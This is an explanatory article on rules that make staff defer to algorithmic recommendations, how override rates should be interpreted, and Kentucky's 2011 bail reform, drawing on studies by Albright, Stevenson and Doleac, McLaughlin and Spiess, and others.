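# Rules that require people to follow algorithms, and what override rates show about human oversight

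## How institutions require people to follow an algorithm

Courts, immigration services, child welfare agencies, hospitals and insurers use algorithms to advise staff who make decisions about people. Staff usually have the final say, but many institutions require those who disagree with the advice to write down a reason, ask a manager, or keep such disagreements below a set number. Managers, regulators and researchers then count how often staff depart from the advice and use the count to draw conclusions about the software or the staff.

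The UK Home Office uses a program called IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases) to recommend enforcement steps for migrants, including those on immigration bail. Caseworkers must give an explanation to reject a recommendation but not to accept one. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes this arrangement, drawing on internal documents that the campaign group obtained after a year of freedom of information requests. The group asks what would stop officials with targets and a backlog from clicking "accept". The Home Office's answer, recorded in a document from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, is that a member of staff considers every recommendation, that there are no targets for accepting or rejecting, and that staff are encouraged to reject recommendations that do not fit. Even if the Home Office sincerely wants caseworkers to reject bad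 recommendations, requiring an explanation only for rejections makes rejecting more work than accepting.

### Predictions, recommendations and overrides

A recommendation is the action that an algorithm or its policy advises, such as releasing a defendant without money bail. It is usually based on a prediction, which is an estimate of how likely some outcome is, such as a 20 percent chance that the defendant will miss court. Someone has to choose a cut-off that turns the estimate into advice, and Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, stresses that this choice is a value judgement. Kentucky's pretrial tool gave each defendant between 0 and 24 points, and the state legislature recommended release without money bail for everyone below 14. If the legislature had set the cut-off at 2, the same points would have led to advice that favoured much harsher bail.

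An override is a decision that departs from the tool's recommendation, as when a judge sets money bail for a defendant whom the tool would release without it. The override rate is the share of recommendations that people override, so 20 overrides in 100 recommendations make a rate of 20 percent. The rate does not measure how many of those 20 overrides were corrective, meaning that they replaced a wrong recommendation with a right decision.

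The best reason to override an algorithm is private information, meaning facts about a case that the person can see and the algorithm cannot. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) give the examples of a defendant's remorse or a gang tattoo in *Man and Machine*, their review of research on judges and risk tools. They distinguish such facts from noise, such as a defendant's manner in court or the judge's own tiredness, which can sway a decision but carries little or no information about what the defendant will do. But a judge who reacts to noise probably feels as well informed as one who has noticed a relevant fact.

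People also fail to override when they should. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. In an experiment with 40 clinicians who looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans, automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors they made with AI help, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026). By contrast, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found only a small general trend towards over-reliance among people who checked court files with AI recommendations, some of them wrong. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign in the existing research that judges rely too heavily on risk scores.

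A person may also see that the advice is wrong but follow it anyway because of a deviation penalty, meaning that she faces worse consequences for a mistake made by overriding the algorithm than for the same mistake made by following it. Albright mentions a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after a person released on low bail committed a lethal crime. Part of the complaint was that the bail did not fit the defendant's risk assessment. Automation bias and the deviation penalty both lead people to agree with the algorithm, but they call for different remedies. Training may help someone who trusts the algorithm too much, though it does little for someone who fears the consequences of disagreeing.

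Two more terms matter for judging the results. Selectively observed outcomes are outcomes known only for some cases because the decision hides the rest. For example, nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have missed court if released. Meaningful human control is oversight by a person who has the information, time, authority and safety from punishment needed to change a decision. Advisers in Polish job centres lacked it between 2014 and 2019, although they had the formal power to override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three groups. According to *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override the algorithm, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues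 (2026) describe the general problem as an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to do it.

### From advice to full automation

Albright describes a spectrum of four settings for using algorithms. In the first, people decide without any algorithmic information. In the second, they see only a prediction, and in the third, they also see a recommendation. In the fourth, an algorithm-based rule dictates the outcome. Much research compares the first and fourth settings to find out whether an algorithm would decide better than people do. Albright studies the step from prediction to recommendation, which changed bail decisions in Kentucky even though judges already had the predictions.

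Institutions' deference rules require people to follow a recommendation or make it harder to depart from one. These rules fall between "people see a recommendation" and "the rule dictates the outcome" on the spectrum, so that range needs more divisions. The grades below run roughly from light to heavy.

| Grade | What it takes to depart from the recommendation |
|---|---|
| Advice only | Nothing. The person may ignore the recommendation. |
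| Default | An active step. The recommendation takes effect unless the person changes it. |
| Written reasons | A recorded explanation for each override. |
| Supervisor's approval | The consent of a second, more senior person. |
| Target for deviations | Room within a limit on the total number or share of overrides. |
| Full automation | No departure is possible before the decision takes effect. |

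The order is only rough, since a rule's wording is a poor guide to its effect in practice. Explain-or-follow rules, for example, all require officials to give reasons for departing from the algorithm, but some make this much easier than others. A Kentucky judge could do it in a few seconds by saying "flight risk" to a court officer on the telephone. A Home Office caseworker who rejects an IPIC recommendation must write an explanation and tick boxes about her reasons, according to press reports relayed by EIN, an immigration law website. Over a day of cases, that is enough extra work to affect what a tired official does.

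Requiring reasons for overrides is still useful, because an organisation that never learns why its staff reject recommendations cannot fix the algorithm. *Human review*, part of the ICO's toolkit for auditing AI systems, tells organisations to log overrides and the reasons for them. The ICO is a regulator that wants strong human review, yet this is some of the same paperwork that Privacy International objects to at the Home Office. The toolkit also tells organisations to record what reviewers considered when making their final decision, which would also cover cases where they agreed with the algorithm. Officials using IPIC must explain their decision only when they reject a recommendation.

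Requiring a supervisor to approve overrides adds delay, and employees must reveal every disagreement with the algorithm to someone who may later appraise them. It can also catch careless overrides, which matters where a mistaken release or a missed diagnosis could kill someone. How strict the rule is depends on the supervisor, ranging from a duty to give reasons, if nearly every override is approved, to something close to automation, if none are.

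Targets, by contrast, apply to the overall rate of overrides and leave each case open. American prisons have a mild version. They use a points score to assign people to minimum, medium or higher custody, and staff may override the score. *Objective Prison Classification* (Hardyman and Austin, 2021), a guide published by the US National Institute of Corrections, gives a general standard of overriding 5 to 15 percent of custody levels, with about half of the overrides downwards and half upwards. If there were only a strict maximum, staff close to the limit would have to consider whether to save an override for a later case, a consideration unrelated to the person whose case they are deciding.

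A decision can be fully automated even when a person takes part in it. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM*, the ICO's guidance on automated decision-making, counts a decision as solely automated when it has no meaningful human involvement. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives an example from recruitment. A hiring manager may weigh up a successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but reject another candidate with one click, without exercising any judgement, because a program gave a low score.

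### Why require deference, and why allow discretion

Supporters of deference rules can point to how uneven human decisions are. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies of asylum cases in which judges differed enormously even though the courts had assigned cases at random, so a claimant's chances depended heavily on which judge they got. They also describe a 2018 study of bail by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which judges released defendants with a 75 percent predicted risk of misconduct (mostly missing court) at nearly the same rate as defendants with a 48 percent risk. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants from across the range of risk rather than concentrating on the riskiest. In the researchers' simulation, replacing the judges with an algorithm could have cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9 percent with no rise in crime, while also reducing racial disparities.

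That is a large gain, but it comes from a simulated machine-learning model that nobody was required to follow, and most courts use much simpler points systems. The evidence that human inconsistency leads to worse outcomes is stronger than the evidence for deferring to any particular tool now in use.

Another argument for deference is democratic. When a legislature has chosen the cut-off, a judge who overrides the recommendation may be rejecting the legislature's policy rather than the algorithm's calculation. Virginia introduced a tool in 2003 to divert low-risk people from prison. Stevenson and Doleac, whose work Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, estimate that judges who always followed it would have given shorter sentences and jailed fewer people, with slightly more reoffending. The legislature had intended roughly this trade-off.

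The first argument for discretion is that algorithms leave out relevant facts. Hardyman and Austin, who favour scoring, write that no instrument can produce the right custody level for everyone, so staff must keep the authority to depart from it. Some tools also perform worse than the people they advise. In one comparison in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review, recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used American pretrial score built on nine factors, were needlessly harsh and misclassified more defendants than judges did when they decided without it. Requiring those judges to follow the recommendations would have made their decisions worse.

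But people who are free to correct an algorithm can also override its good advice, and they do not reliably use that freedom to remove unfairness. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some saw recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others saw recommendations from a system that was not. The participants were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

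Whether overrides improve decisions depends largely on whether the benefit of people's private information outweighs the harm from noise in their judgment in the cases they override. This can differ between two courthouses that use the same tool, and it can't be determined from the override rate.

### Three readings of an override rate

People commonly take an override rate as evidence of one of three things.

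Some take a high override rate to mean that the algorithm makes mistakes, reasoning that if experienced staff keep rejecting its advice, the advice is probably bad. Hardyman and Austin list high override rates among the problems that have led prison agencies to reassess and modify their scoring systems.

Others blame the staff for the same override rate. They see the algorithm as consistent and think each override allows a person's habits or prejudices to affect the decision. Stevenson and Doleac's Virginia data give this view some support. Judges departed from the recommendations more leniently or more harshly depending on defendants' age, marital status and employment, and race predicted longer sentences for Black defendants, a pattern that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think may reflect bias against an out-group.

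The last way to read an override rate is as evidence about oversight itself. Some overrides are a good sign because they show that a person is checking the system's output, while a rate near zero suggests that people are approving it without checking. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the UK regulator took this view that year, saying that the law may treat decisions as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output.

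These readings conflict because the same override rate can seem good or bad. A high rate may be taken to mean that the tool is faulty, that staff are at fault, or that staff are vigilant. A low rate can come from an excellent algorithm, from staff who trust it too much, or from staff who are afraid to depart from it. The remedies also conflict. An agency that blames its staff for a high rate will tighten the rule requiring them to defer to the algorithm. The override rate will probably then fall, which will look like evidence that the algorithm has improved.

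Hardyman and Austin's guide contains all three readings of override rates within a few pages. They treat high rates as a reason to revise the tool, but also warn that overrides can undermine consistency if staff use them badly, and that staff who rarely override may not be exercising professional judgement. Their range of 5 to 15 percent is a compromise between these concerns. They also call for an even split between upward and downward changes, which is sensible because it would expose a unit whose staff only ever made custody harsher. But a prison could meet both requirements while overriding the wrong 10 percent of cases.

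Institutions also disagree on what a normal override rate is. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 percent of cases. The EDPS comments that this may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about whether the officers were judging for themselves. That 5 percent override rate would just satisfy the American prison standard. In a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, judges followed its recommendations only about 70 percent of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who never saw the score.

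*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reviewing individual cases as well as override rates, because frequent correction doesn't necessarily mean good oversight. That is right, but a review of bail cases will miss some mistakes because some outcomes are never observed. If a judge overrides advice to detain and the defendant commits a crime, everyone can see it, but if a judge overrides advice to release and the defendant stays in jail, the file can't show whether the defendant would have committed one. A record of overrides therefore makes lenient overrides look more mistaken than harsh ones, even if judges are equally often wrong in both directions.

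## What can raise or lower an override rate

An override rate counts both overrides that fix mistakes and overrides that create them, so it would be hard to interpret even if a court knew the right answer in every case. It also rises or falls for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as how much trouble an override causes the person who makes it.

### The arithmetic of a yes-or-no decision

Take a decision with two options, such as release or detain. Let e be the share of cases in which the algorithm's recommendation is wrong. Let h be the share of those wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides, and f the share of the correct ones that she overrides. Then:

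Override rate = eh + (1 − e)f

Error rate after review = e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

With only two options, overriding a wrong recommendation always corrects it, and overriding a correct one always produces an error. Both eh and (1 − e)f therefore raise the override rate, but eh reduces errors and (1 − e)f increases them. The table applies the formulas to four imaginary reviewers who each see the same 1,000 cases, 100 of which have wrong recommendations.

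| Reviewer | Wrong advice overridden | Correct advice overridden | Override rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80 | 20 | 10% | 40 |
| Random | about 10 | about 90 | 10% | about 180 |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100 |
| Suspicious | 95 | 105 | 20% | 110 |

The careful reviewer leaves 40 errors, 20 that she missed and 20 that she introduced. The random reviewer overrides 100 cases at random and leaves about 180 errors, far more than the 100 that would remain without review. Both have an override rate of 10 percent. Even an auditor who knew that the algorithm had made 100 errors could conclude from that rate only that between 0 and 200 remained.

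The suspicious reviewer is a more realistic worry than the random one, because nobody deliberately reviews cases at random. She catches more of the algorithm's errors than anyone else in the table, but she also overrides 105 good recommendations. Her 20 percent override rate makes her look vigilant, yet the court would have done slightly better by accepting every recommendation.

Review reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the overrides correct a mistake. That threshold assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If releasing someone who then misses court is four times as bad as jailing someone needlessly, a judge should override advice to detain only when she is at least 80 percent sure that the defendant will turn up. She should override advice to release when she thinks there is more than a 20 percent chance that he will miss court. A court could therefore want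 quite different standards for the two kinds of override.

A change in the override rate is easier to interpret than the rate itself if h and f stay the same. If a software update halves the algorithm's errors and the careful reviewer works as before, her override rate falls from 10 percent to about 6 percent. If the errors double, it rises to about 18 percent. A prison agency that revises its scoring system after a jump in overrides is assuming that more overrides mean more algorithm errors, and it may well be right. But h and f depend on the reviewer's skill, incentives and workload, and these can change at the same time as the software.

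### When a bad override costs more than bad advice

McLaughlin and Spiess's *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (2024) builds on their earlier model, in which a recommendation gives people information and also changes the consequences they face for a mistake. The second effect is the deviation penalty.

A judge who faces no penalty uses the case and the algorithm's advice to estimate the risk, p, that the defendant will miss court or commit a crime. If a needless detention causes a loss of cI and a release that goes wrong causes a loss of cII, the expected loss is p × cII from release and (1 − p) × cI from detention. Release is the better choice when p is at most cI/(cI + cII). With losses of 1 and 4, that cut-off is 1/5, or 20 percent.

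Now suppose the algorithm recommends detention, and the judge faces an extra penalty D if she releases the defendant anyway and the release goes wrong. Her loss from a bad release rises to cII + D, so her cut-off falls to cI/(cI + cII + D). If D is 5, the cut-off is 10 percent.

Suppose a judge puts a defendant's risk at 15 percent after taking the algorithm's advice into account. The court treats a mistaken release as four times as bad as a mistaken detention, so by its weights, releasing him has an expected loss of 0.15 × 4 = 0.60, detaining him has an expected loss of 0.85 × 1 = 0.85, and he should be released. The judge treats a mistaken release as nine times as bad, which raises the expected loss from releasing him to 0.15 × 9 = 1.35, so she detains him. She hasn't misjudged the case or trusted the algorithm too much. She may even think its advice to detain him is wrong, but the court's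 records will show that she agreed with it.

The penalty is probably much weaker for overrides toward caution. A judge who detains a defendant against advice to release him is unlikely to get into trouble, since nobody will see how the defendant would have behaved. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test may annoy an insurer, but is less likely to be sued than one who skips a test the software recommended. In the model, penalizing only the less cautious overrides lowers the overall rate and makes the remaining overrides more cautious on balance. Albright's study of Kentucky offers some evidence on how far recommendations shift blame in real courts.

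A very large penalty can also mislead an auditor. As the penalty D grows, the judge releases against advice only when she is nearly certain, so almost all of her remaining overrides turn out well. An auditor who sampled those overrides would find excellent judgement, but the harmful decisions are among the cases where she followed the advice, which the auditor has no particular reason to check. In the model, larger penalties never improve decisions and generally make them worse. If the algorithm has much less information than the judge, giving her a recommendation can lead to worse decisions than giving her none.

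That conclusion assumes that the judge and the institution agree about how bad each mistake is, which supporters of deference rules would dispute. A judge who cares much less about missed court dates than the legislature does will release too many people by the legislature's standard. A penalty could then bring her decisions closer to the policy, even though it would keep her from using some of her private information.

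Explain-or-follow rules require the person to write an explanation whether or not the override turns out well. If the burden of writing it is d, the judge's cut-off for releasing against advice becomes (cI − d)/(cI + cII). With cI still at 1 and cII at 4, a d of only 0.5 lowers the cut-off to 10 percent, the same drop as a penalty of 5 for bad outcomes. A small but certain burden can therefore matter as much as a large but uncertain penalty. If d is greater than 1, the judge never releases anyone against advice, even when she is completely sure that the defendant is harmless. A penalty for bad outcomes doesn't have that effect, because a judge who is sure of being right doesn't expect to incur it.

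People may act as if they faced a penalty even where no rule or manager imposes one. The model allows for loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size. If the judge treats the advised action as her starting point, a bad result from departing from it feels like a loss. If she weighs such losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, she would treat advice to detain exactly as if it came with the penalty of 5. Removing a formal penalty may therefore raise the override rate less than a reformer expects. The model can't predict the size of the change, because researchers would have to measure D in each institution.

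### Changing the advice

An institution that can't remove the penalty for overriding an algorithm can change what the algorithm recommends. One remedy is to recommend less often the option that people are penalised for rejecting, so that the penalty affects fewer decisions. If judges are afraid to release defendants when the tool recommends detention, the tool should recommend detention in fewer cases.

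A simple example from the model shows roughly how much this helps. The judge and the algorithm each receive one number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the defendant misses court if the two numbers add up to at least 1. With the costs used above, an algorithm that decided alone should detain everyone whose number is above 0.2. If it only advises the judge and there is no penalty, it should recommend detention only above 0.5, because the judge will combine the advice with what she knows. Adding the penalty of 5 raises the best cut-off to about 0.515. Using this new cut-off recovers only about 3 percent of the harm the penalty caused, though the penalty does little harm in this example.

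The other remedy is to withhold advice when the algorithm is uncertain. In the same example, letting the tool give no recommendation in the middle range cuts the expected loss from mistakes by about a third. Most of this gain would occur even if there were no penalty, because three possible messages give the judge more information than two. The rest comes from freeing her from the penalty in the cases where her own information is most useful. In the model, some policy of this kind always does at least as well as the judge alone and the algorithm alone, provided that giving no recommendation carries no penalty of its own. That condition might fail if staff or their managers came to treat "no recommendation" as a warning.

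In the 2024 paper, McLaughlin and Spiess no longer assume a particular reason why people follow advice, only that a recommendation never pushes anyone away from the recommended action. In each case, a person then either follows the recommendation or does what she would have done without one. This lets them separate the result of following every recommendation from the further effect of people's overrides, which may be good or bad. The recommendations that lead to the best final decisions can be worse than others if staff follow every one, because they are designed with the expectation that people will override some. A well-designed tool could therefore have a higher override rate than a worse one.

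McLaughlin and Spiess tested selective advice in an online hiring game. Participants made decisions about 25 imaginary applicants, whose quality depended on whether their personality type suited the job. Participants were told only the job, while the algorithm had only the personality type. Participants did best with an algorithm designed on the assumption that they would take its advice only when they were uncertain. They outperformed participants who received ordinary predictive advice, and also did better than either people or the algorithm alone. This last result is unusual, since McLaughlin and Spiess cite a 2021 review of 53 studies in which people with algorithmic help outperformed both in only 16. However, the game had a known rule for who was a good applicant, and the experiment varied the advice rather than the consequences of rejecting it. It is therefore better evidence that selective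 advice helps in general than that it helps people who are afraid to reject advice.

Withholding advice in some cases also changes the override rate, because those cases no longer count toward it. Suppose staff override 100 of 1,000 recommendations, including 60 of the 300 made in borderline cases. If the tool stops giving recommendations in borderline cases, 40 overrides remain among 700 recommendations. The rate drops from 10 percent to under 6 percent, even if every person receives the same decision as before.

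### Saving overrides for later

Staff whose overrides are limited may save some for later cases. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) model this in *Budgeting Discretion* with a caseworker who has K overrides to use over T periods. In each period, two households need the same place. The rule gives it to the household in greater need, and the caseworker can override the rule if the other household would benefit more. Her gain from overriding is the difference between the two benefits. In half of the periods she has nothing to gain, because the needier household would also benefit more.

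Her best strategy is to override only if the gain is at least as large as the value of saving that override for the remaining periods. Suppose she has two periods left and one override. In each period, overriding has a 50 percent chance of gaining nothing, a 25 percent chance of gaining 2 and a 25 percent chance of gaining 10. An override saved for the second period is worth 3 on average, so in the first period she should use it for a gain of 10 but not for a gain of 2. In the second period she would accept either gain. Her chance of overriding is 25 percent in the first period and 37.5 percent in the second.

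If overriding instead gains exactly 6 whenever it gains anything, the average is still 3, but she should now take the first opportunity. Her chance of overriding is 50 percent in the first period and 25 percent in the second. Only the spread of the gains differs between the two versions, and waiting is worthwhile when a few cases have very large gains.

Pokharel and colleagues prove more generally that, for a broad class of distributions, the size of the gains has no effect on how often the caseworker overrides. Multiplying every gain by 100 also multiplies the value of waiting by 100, so she makes the same choices. Two offices could therefore have the same override rate even if one office's overrides kept families out of danger and the other's made only slight improvements.

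Few agencies set a fixed number of overrides. The researchers mostly mean softer limits, such as available housing places, managers' oversight and staff time. Override targets like the one for American prisons come closer to a fixed limit.

The researchers compared the model with real decisions using records of homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers placed households either in emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. They used their own judgement and had no scoring tool to override, so the researchers inferred a baseline rule from the placements. They trained a small decision tree on 34 facts about each household to predict where caseworkers usually sent similar households, and counted any placement that differed from the prediction as an override.

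On this measure the override rate was 21.3 percent. It ranged from 23.4 percent with the simplest tree to 18.8 percent with a much more flexible model, even though the placements were the same. Some of these "overrides" may be routine decisions that the tree was too simple to capture. This is a particular problem with inferring the rule, because an agency with a real algorithm would at least know what the algorithm had recommended.

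The direction of caseworkers' overrides varied with the type of housing that had recently opened up. When 4.4 more households than usual (one standard deviation) had left transitional housing in the previous week, caseworkers' odds of overriding the rule to send a household to a shelter instead of transitional housing were 19 percent lower. When 5.7 more households than usual had left shelters, those odds were 16 percent higher. Caseworkers were less likely to move a household up from a predicted shelter place to transitional housing after shelter places opened. They may have been more likely to do so after transitional places opened, but that result could be chance. The overall override rate hardly changed with either kind of opening, so someone tracking only that rate would have missed these shifts.

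The overall override rate varied by day of the week and by month. The odds of an override were 24 percent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, which would raise a rate of 21 percent to about 25 percent. They were 24 percent lower at weekends, and 41 percent lower in December than in October, when the federal fiscal year begins. Pokharel and colleagues present these differences only as a description of when overrides happened. The pattern looks like people spending a budget early, but it could have other causes. Fewer staff work at weekends, and households that wait until Monday may be in worse shape than the usual weekday cases, so caseworkers might disagree with the rule more often even if they aren't rationing anything. Pokharel and colleagues also looked for signs that overrides became more sensitive to the number of remaining places as the fiscal year went on, and found none.

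The model gives another reason to doubt the budget explanation. In the researchers' simulations, gains without extreme values mostly led to a steady rate of overriding, with little or no rush at the start, so the theory does not clearly predict a large Monday peak. The results on free places are more convincing, though they would also fit the simpler explanation that caseworkers use whatever places are available.

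When St. Louis caseworkers overrode the rule to move households up to transitional housing, those households had larger estimated benefits from the move than nearly all randomly chosen groups of households for which the rule predicted shelter. For households moved down to shelter, the estimated effect of the move was no different from that of a random group. These are estimates of what each placement would do for a household, so they can't prove that any particular override was right. But they suggest that caseworkers chose well when they moved households up, and they provide no similar evidence for moves down. The 21.3 percent figure doesn't capture this difference.

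### What to record besides the rate

An institution that wants to know whether its overrides help should count them separately by direction. A court, for example, would count releases against advice to detain separately from detentions against advice to release. If only the number of such releases falls after a new rule takes effect, fear of blame is a more likely explanation than a better algorithm, which would tend to reduce both kinds of override.

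Recorded reasons help to separate overrides based on private information from those made because, for example, a bed was free. But they don't reveal cases where someone disagreed with the recommendation and followed it anyway. The judge who detained the 15 percent defendant and the caseworker who saved her override for a better case are both recorded as agreeing. To find such disagreements, an institution could ask staff to record a provisional decision in a sample of cases before they see the recommendation. This takes time and may make some people less willing to accept good advice, so it is better suited to occasional audits than to routine use.

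Case difficulty can affect the override rate because reviewers don't all see the same cases. If the records include the algorithm's score and its distance from the cut-off, a manager can compare decisions on similar cases rather than compare days that had different cases. The records should also include the cases in which the tool gave no advice, so that a change in how often it gives advice isn't mistaken for a change in staff behavior.

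Estimating h and f from these records requires outcome data, both for cases where staff followed the advice and for cases where they overrode it. A hospital can often find out later whether a patient was ill. In bail cases, researchers can't observe what detained defendants would have done if released, so they have to estimate it.

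## Kentucky's bail law of 2011

In 2011 Kentucky's legislature passed House Bill 463, which made release without money bail the default for defendants whom the state ranked as low or moderate risk. The law set no default for high-risk defendants. Judges could therefore override the default only by being harsher, so Kentucky's override rate doesn't combine harsher and more lenient overrides.

Money bail is a sum that a defendant must post to get out of jail before trial. A judge can instead release the defendant on their own recognizance, which is a promise to return to court, or on an unsecured bond, which costs nothing unless the defendant breaks that promise. Defendants without savings may have to wait for trial in jail if the judge sets money bail. The Intercept describes a Kentucky man with a moderate risk score who was arrested for burglary. The default for his score was release without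 money bail, but the judge set bail at $15,000. The man worked at a Subway restaurant and couldn't pay. He pleaded guilty after six months in jail and received five years of probation.

According to Albright, a pretrial officer employed by the court interviewed each defendant and filled in a checklist covering factors such as missed court dates, pending cases and whether the defendant had a local address. Scores of 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Within 24 hours of the booking, the officer telephoned a judge, who heard about the defendant and the alleged offence and decided bail in a few minutes. The officer gave the judge the risk level but not the score, so defendants with 6 and 13 points were both reported as "moderate".

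Officers could already mention the risk level before June 2011. The new law added a recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. These groups made up about 90 percent of cases, but judges had been granting such release in only 32 percent. Albright calculates that a recommendation matching existing practice would have covered only scores below 4, whereas the legislature's covered every score below 14. Because the cut-off was so far from what judges were used to, a high override rate was likely however good the score was.

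### What judges had to do

The House passed the bill 97 to 2 and the Senate passed it 38 to 0, according to the Kentucky General Assembly's record of *House Bill 463*. Researchers usually say the law required judges to consider the risk score, but its wording was less direct.

The bail section of the Kentucky Revised Statutes, *Pretrial release and bail options* (2011), required courts to consider whether a defendant was likely to flee, miss trial or endanger the public. If the risk was low, the court "shall order" release on recognizance or an unsecured bond. If it was moderate, the court had to release the defendant on the same terms but also consider extra conditions, such as GPS monitoring or drug testing. The section does not mention a score. Risk assessments appear in another part of the 2011 law, *Judicial guidelines for pretrial release of moderate-risk or high-risk defendants*, which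 directed the state's Supreme Court to write recommended guidelines for those two groups. Judges had to consider the guidelines.

The Kentucky General Assembly added the explicit duty in 2012 with *An Act relating to the criminal justice system*, under which a court judging a defendant's risk "shall consider the pretrial risk assessment" along with a list of other factors. The act limited this duty and the release default to defendants whom officers could interview and identify. The Kentucky Revised Statutes still contained the default, in the same words, in January 2025.

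Under this wording, the default depends on the defendant's risk, and the score is only part of the evidence. A judge who believed that a defendant with a moderate score was very likely to flee could lawfully set money bail. Researchers reasonably count that as an override, because the judge departed from the action the state had attached to the score, but legally it may be only a finding about the defendant.

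Kentucky's 2011 law was one of the lightest deference rules, and its duty to give written reasons was narrower than most accounts suggest. The law gave jailed defendants a credit of $100 towards their bail for each day in jail, unless the court found them a flight risk or a danger to others. A court that refused release under this credit rule had to explain why in a written order. The Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Pretrial release of defendant charged with offense* also required courts to write down their reasons for refusing release in some drug cases where probation was the expected sentence. Neither duty covered the ordinary decision to set money bail for a low- or moderate-risk defendant. Judges did give a reason for that decision in practice, but Albright reports that a few spoken words to the pretrial officer were enough. According to The Intercept, nobody oversaw how judges used the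 scores, and judges faced no penalty for ignoring them.

### A rise in release that faded

Megan Stevenson, a law professor, studied the law's effects in a 2018 article. She looked at whether judges required money and whether defendants got out before trial, which also depends on whether they could pay. In the months after the law took effect, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, The Intercept reports. The total share released before trial, with or without bail, rose much less.

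In the policy brief *Roadblock to Reform*, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculate that the release rate among low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation. They report that it rose by only four points, from 63 to 67 percent.

The gap between 13 points and 4 probably consists largely of people who would have paid. Kentucky law allows courts to accept a deposit of 10 percent of the bail, and someone who can raise that leaves jail just as someone with an unsecured bond does. If nothing else changed, about nine of every 13 people who newly avoided money bail would have been released anyway. They benefited by keeping their money, but sparing them the payment did not reduce the jail population, as the reform was meant to do.

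House Bill 463 also changed which people came before a judge. Albright notes that it required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. People arrested for such offences are presumably among the easiest to release, so without them the later figures could understate the law's effect.

By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the early rise in release without money bail had disappeared, and Stevenson told The Intercept that judges "were going back to their prior ways". Stevenson and Doleac report that the overall release rate fell below its old level within a couple of years. Kentucky replaced its own score with the Public Safety Assessment in 2013, but The Intercept reports that the switch had no effect on how many people were released, so the new tool is unlikely to explain the decline. A change in the kinds of people police arrested might explain some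 of it. Before-and-after comparisons also become less reliable as more time passes after the law.

Judges varied widely in how often they followed the default. Some granted release without money bail to more than 70 percent of their low- and moderate-risk defendants, and others almost never did. The median judge granted it to 37 percent, and so overrode the default about two-thirds of the time.

The override rate alone can't show whether judges ignored the recommendation, because it doesn't measure what they would have done without it. If a judge used to demand money from 80 percent of these defendants and now demands it from 63 percent, the default has changed many of her decisions, even though she still rejects it in most cases.

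### What the recommendation changed

Albright estimated this effect from about 131,000 first bail decisions made between March 2011 and June 2013, when the formula for the score stayed the same. She left out offences for which the law required police to stop making arrests, so that cases before and after June 2011 would be comparable.

Her first method was differences-in-differences. She measured how much lenient bail, meaning release without money bail, increased among low- and moderate-risk defendants after the law took effect. She then subtracted the change among high-risk defendants, who had no recommendation before or after the law, to remove the effect of anything that made judges more lenient or more severe with everyone. The remaining increase was 15 percentage points from a starting rate of 31 percent, so lenient bail became about 50 percent more common.

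This method assumes that the two groups would have changed in parallel if the law had never passed. They did so in the months before June 2011, but Albright had less than three months of earlier data to check, because the state had changed its formula that March. Judges might also have taken the lack of a recommendation as a warning against releasing high-risk defendants, and a fall in that group's release rate would have inflated the estimate. Albright's figures show little sign of this, since judges treated high-risk defendants almost exactly as before.

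The second method, differences-in-discontinuities, compares cases near the 14-point cut-off. Defendants with 13 and 14 points have nearly the same predicted risk, but after June 2011 lenient bail was recommended only for those with 13. Judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to grant it just below the cut-off than just above. Not all of this jump can be attributed to the recommendation, because defendants below the cut-off were also labeled "moderate" instead of "high" and were less likely to have an earlier felony conviction. But both differences existed before the law, when the jump was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting this earlier jump leaves an estimated effect of 6.2 percentage points. Only 16 percent of defendants with 14 points received lenient bail, so this is an increase of about 40 percent.

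Before the law, an officer could leave the risk level out of the telephone call, so some judges may have been reacting after it to a label they hadn't heard before. To estimate how common this was, Albright used the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The jump at that boundary was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. Dividing the first by the second suggests that judges were already using the labels in about 80 percent of cases before the law.

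She could then work out how much of the 6.2 points might come from the labels. Before the law, the 6.5-point jump at the higher cut-off combined 80 percent of the label's full effect with the effect of the felony convictions. If the convictions had no effect, the label's full effect would be 6.5 ÷ 0.80, or about 8.1 points. By extending the label to the other 20 percent of cases, the law would add at most 1.6 points. The recommendation alone therefore raised lenient bail by 4.6 to 6.2 points, or 30 to 40 percent. That range reflects uncertainty about the labels but leaves out statistical error, which is considerable for the few months before the law.

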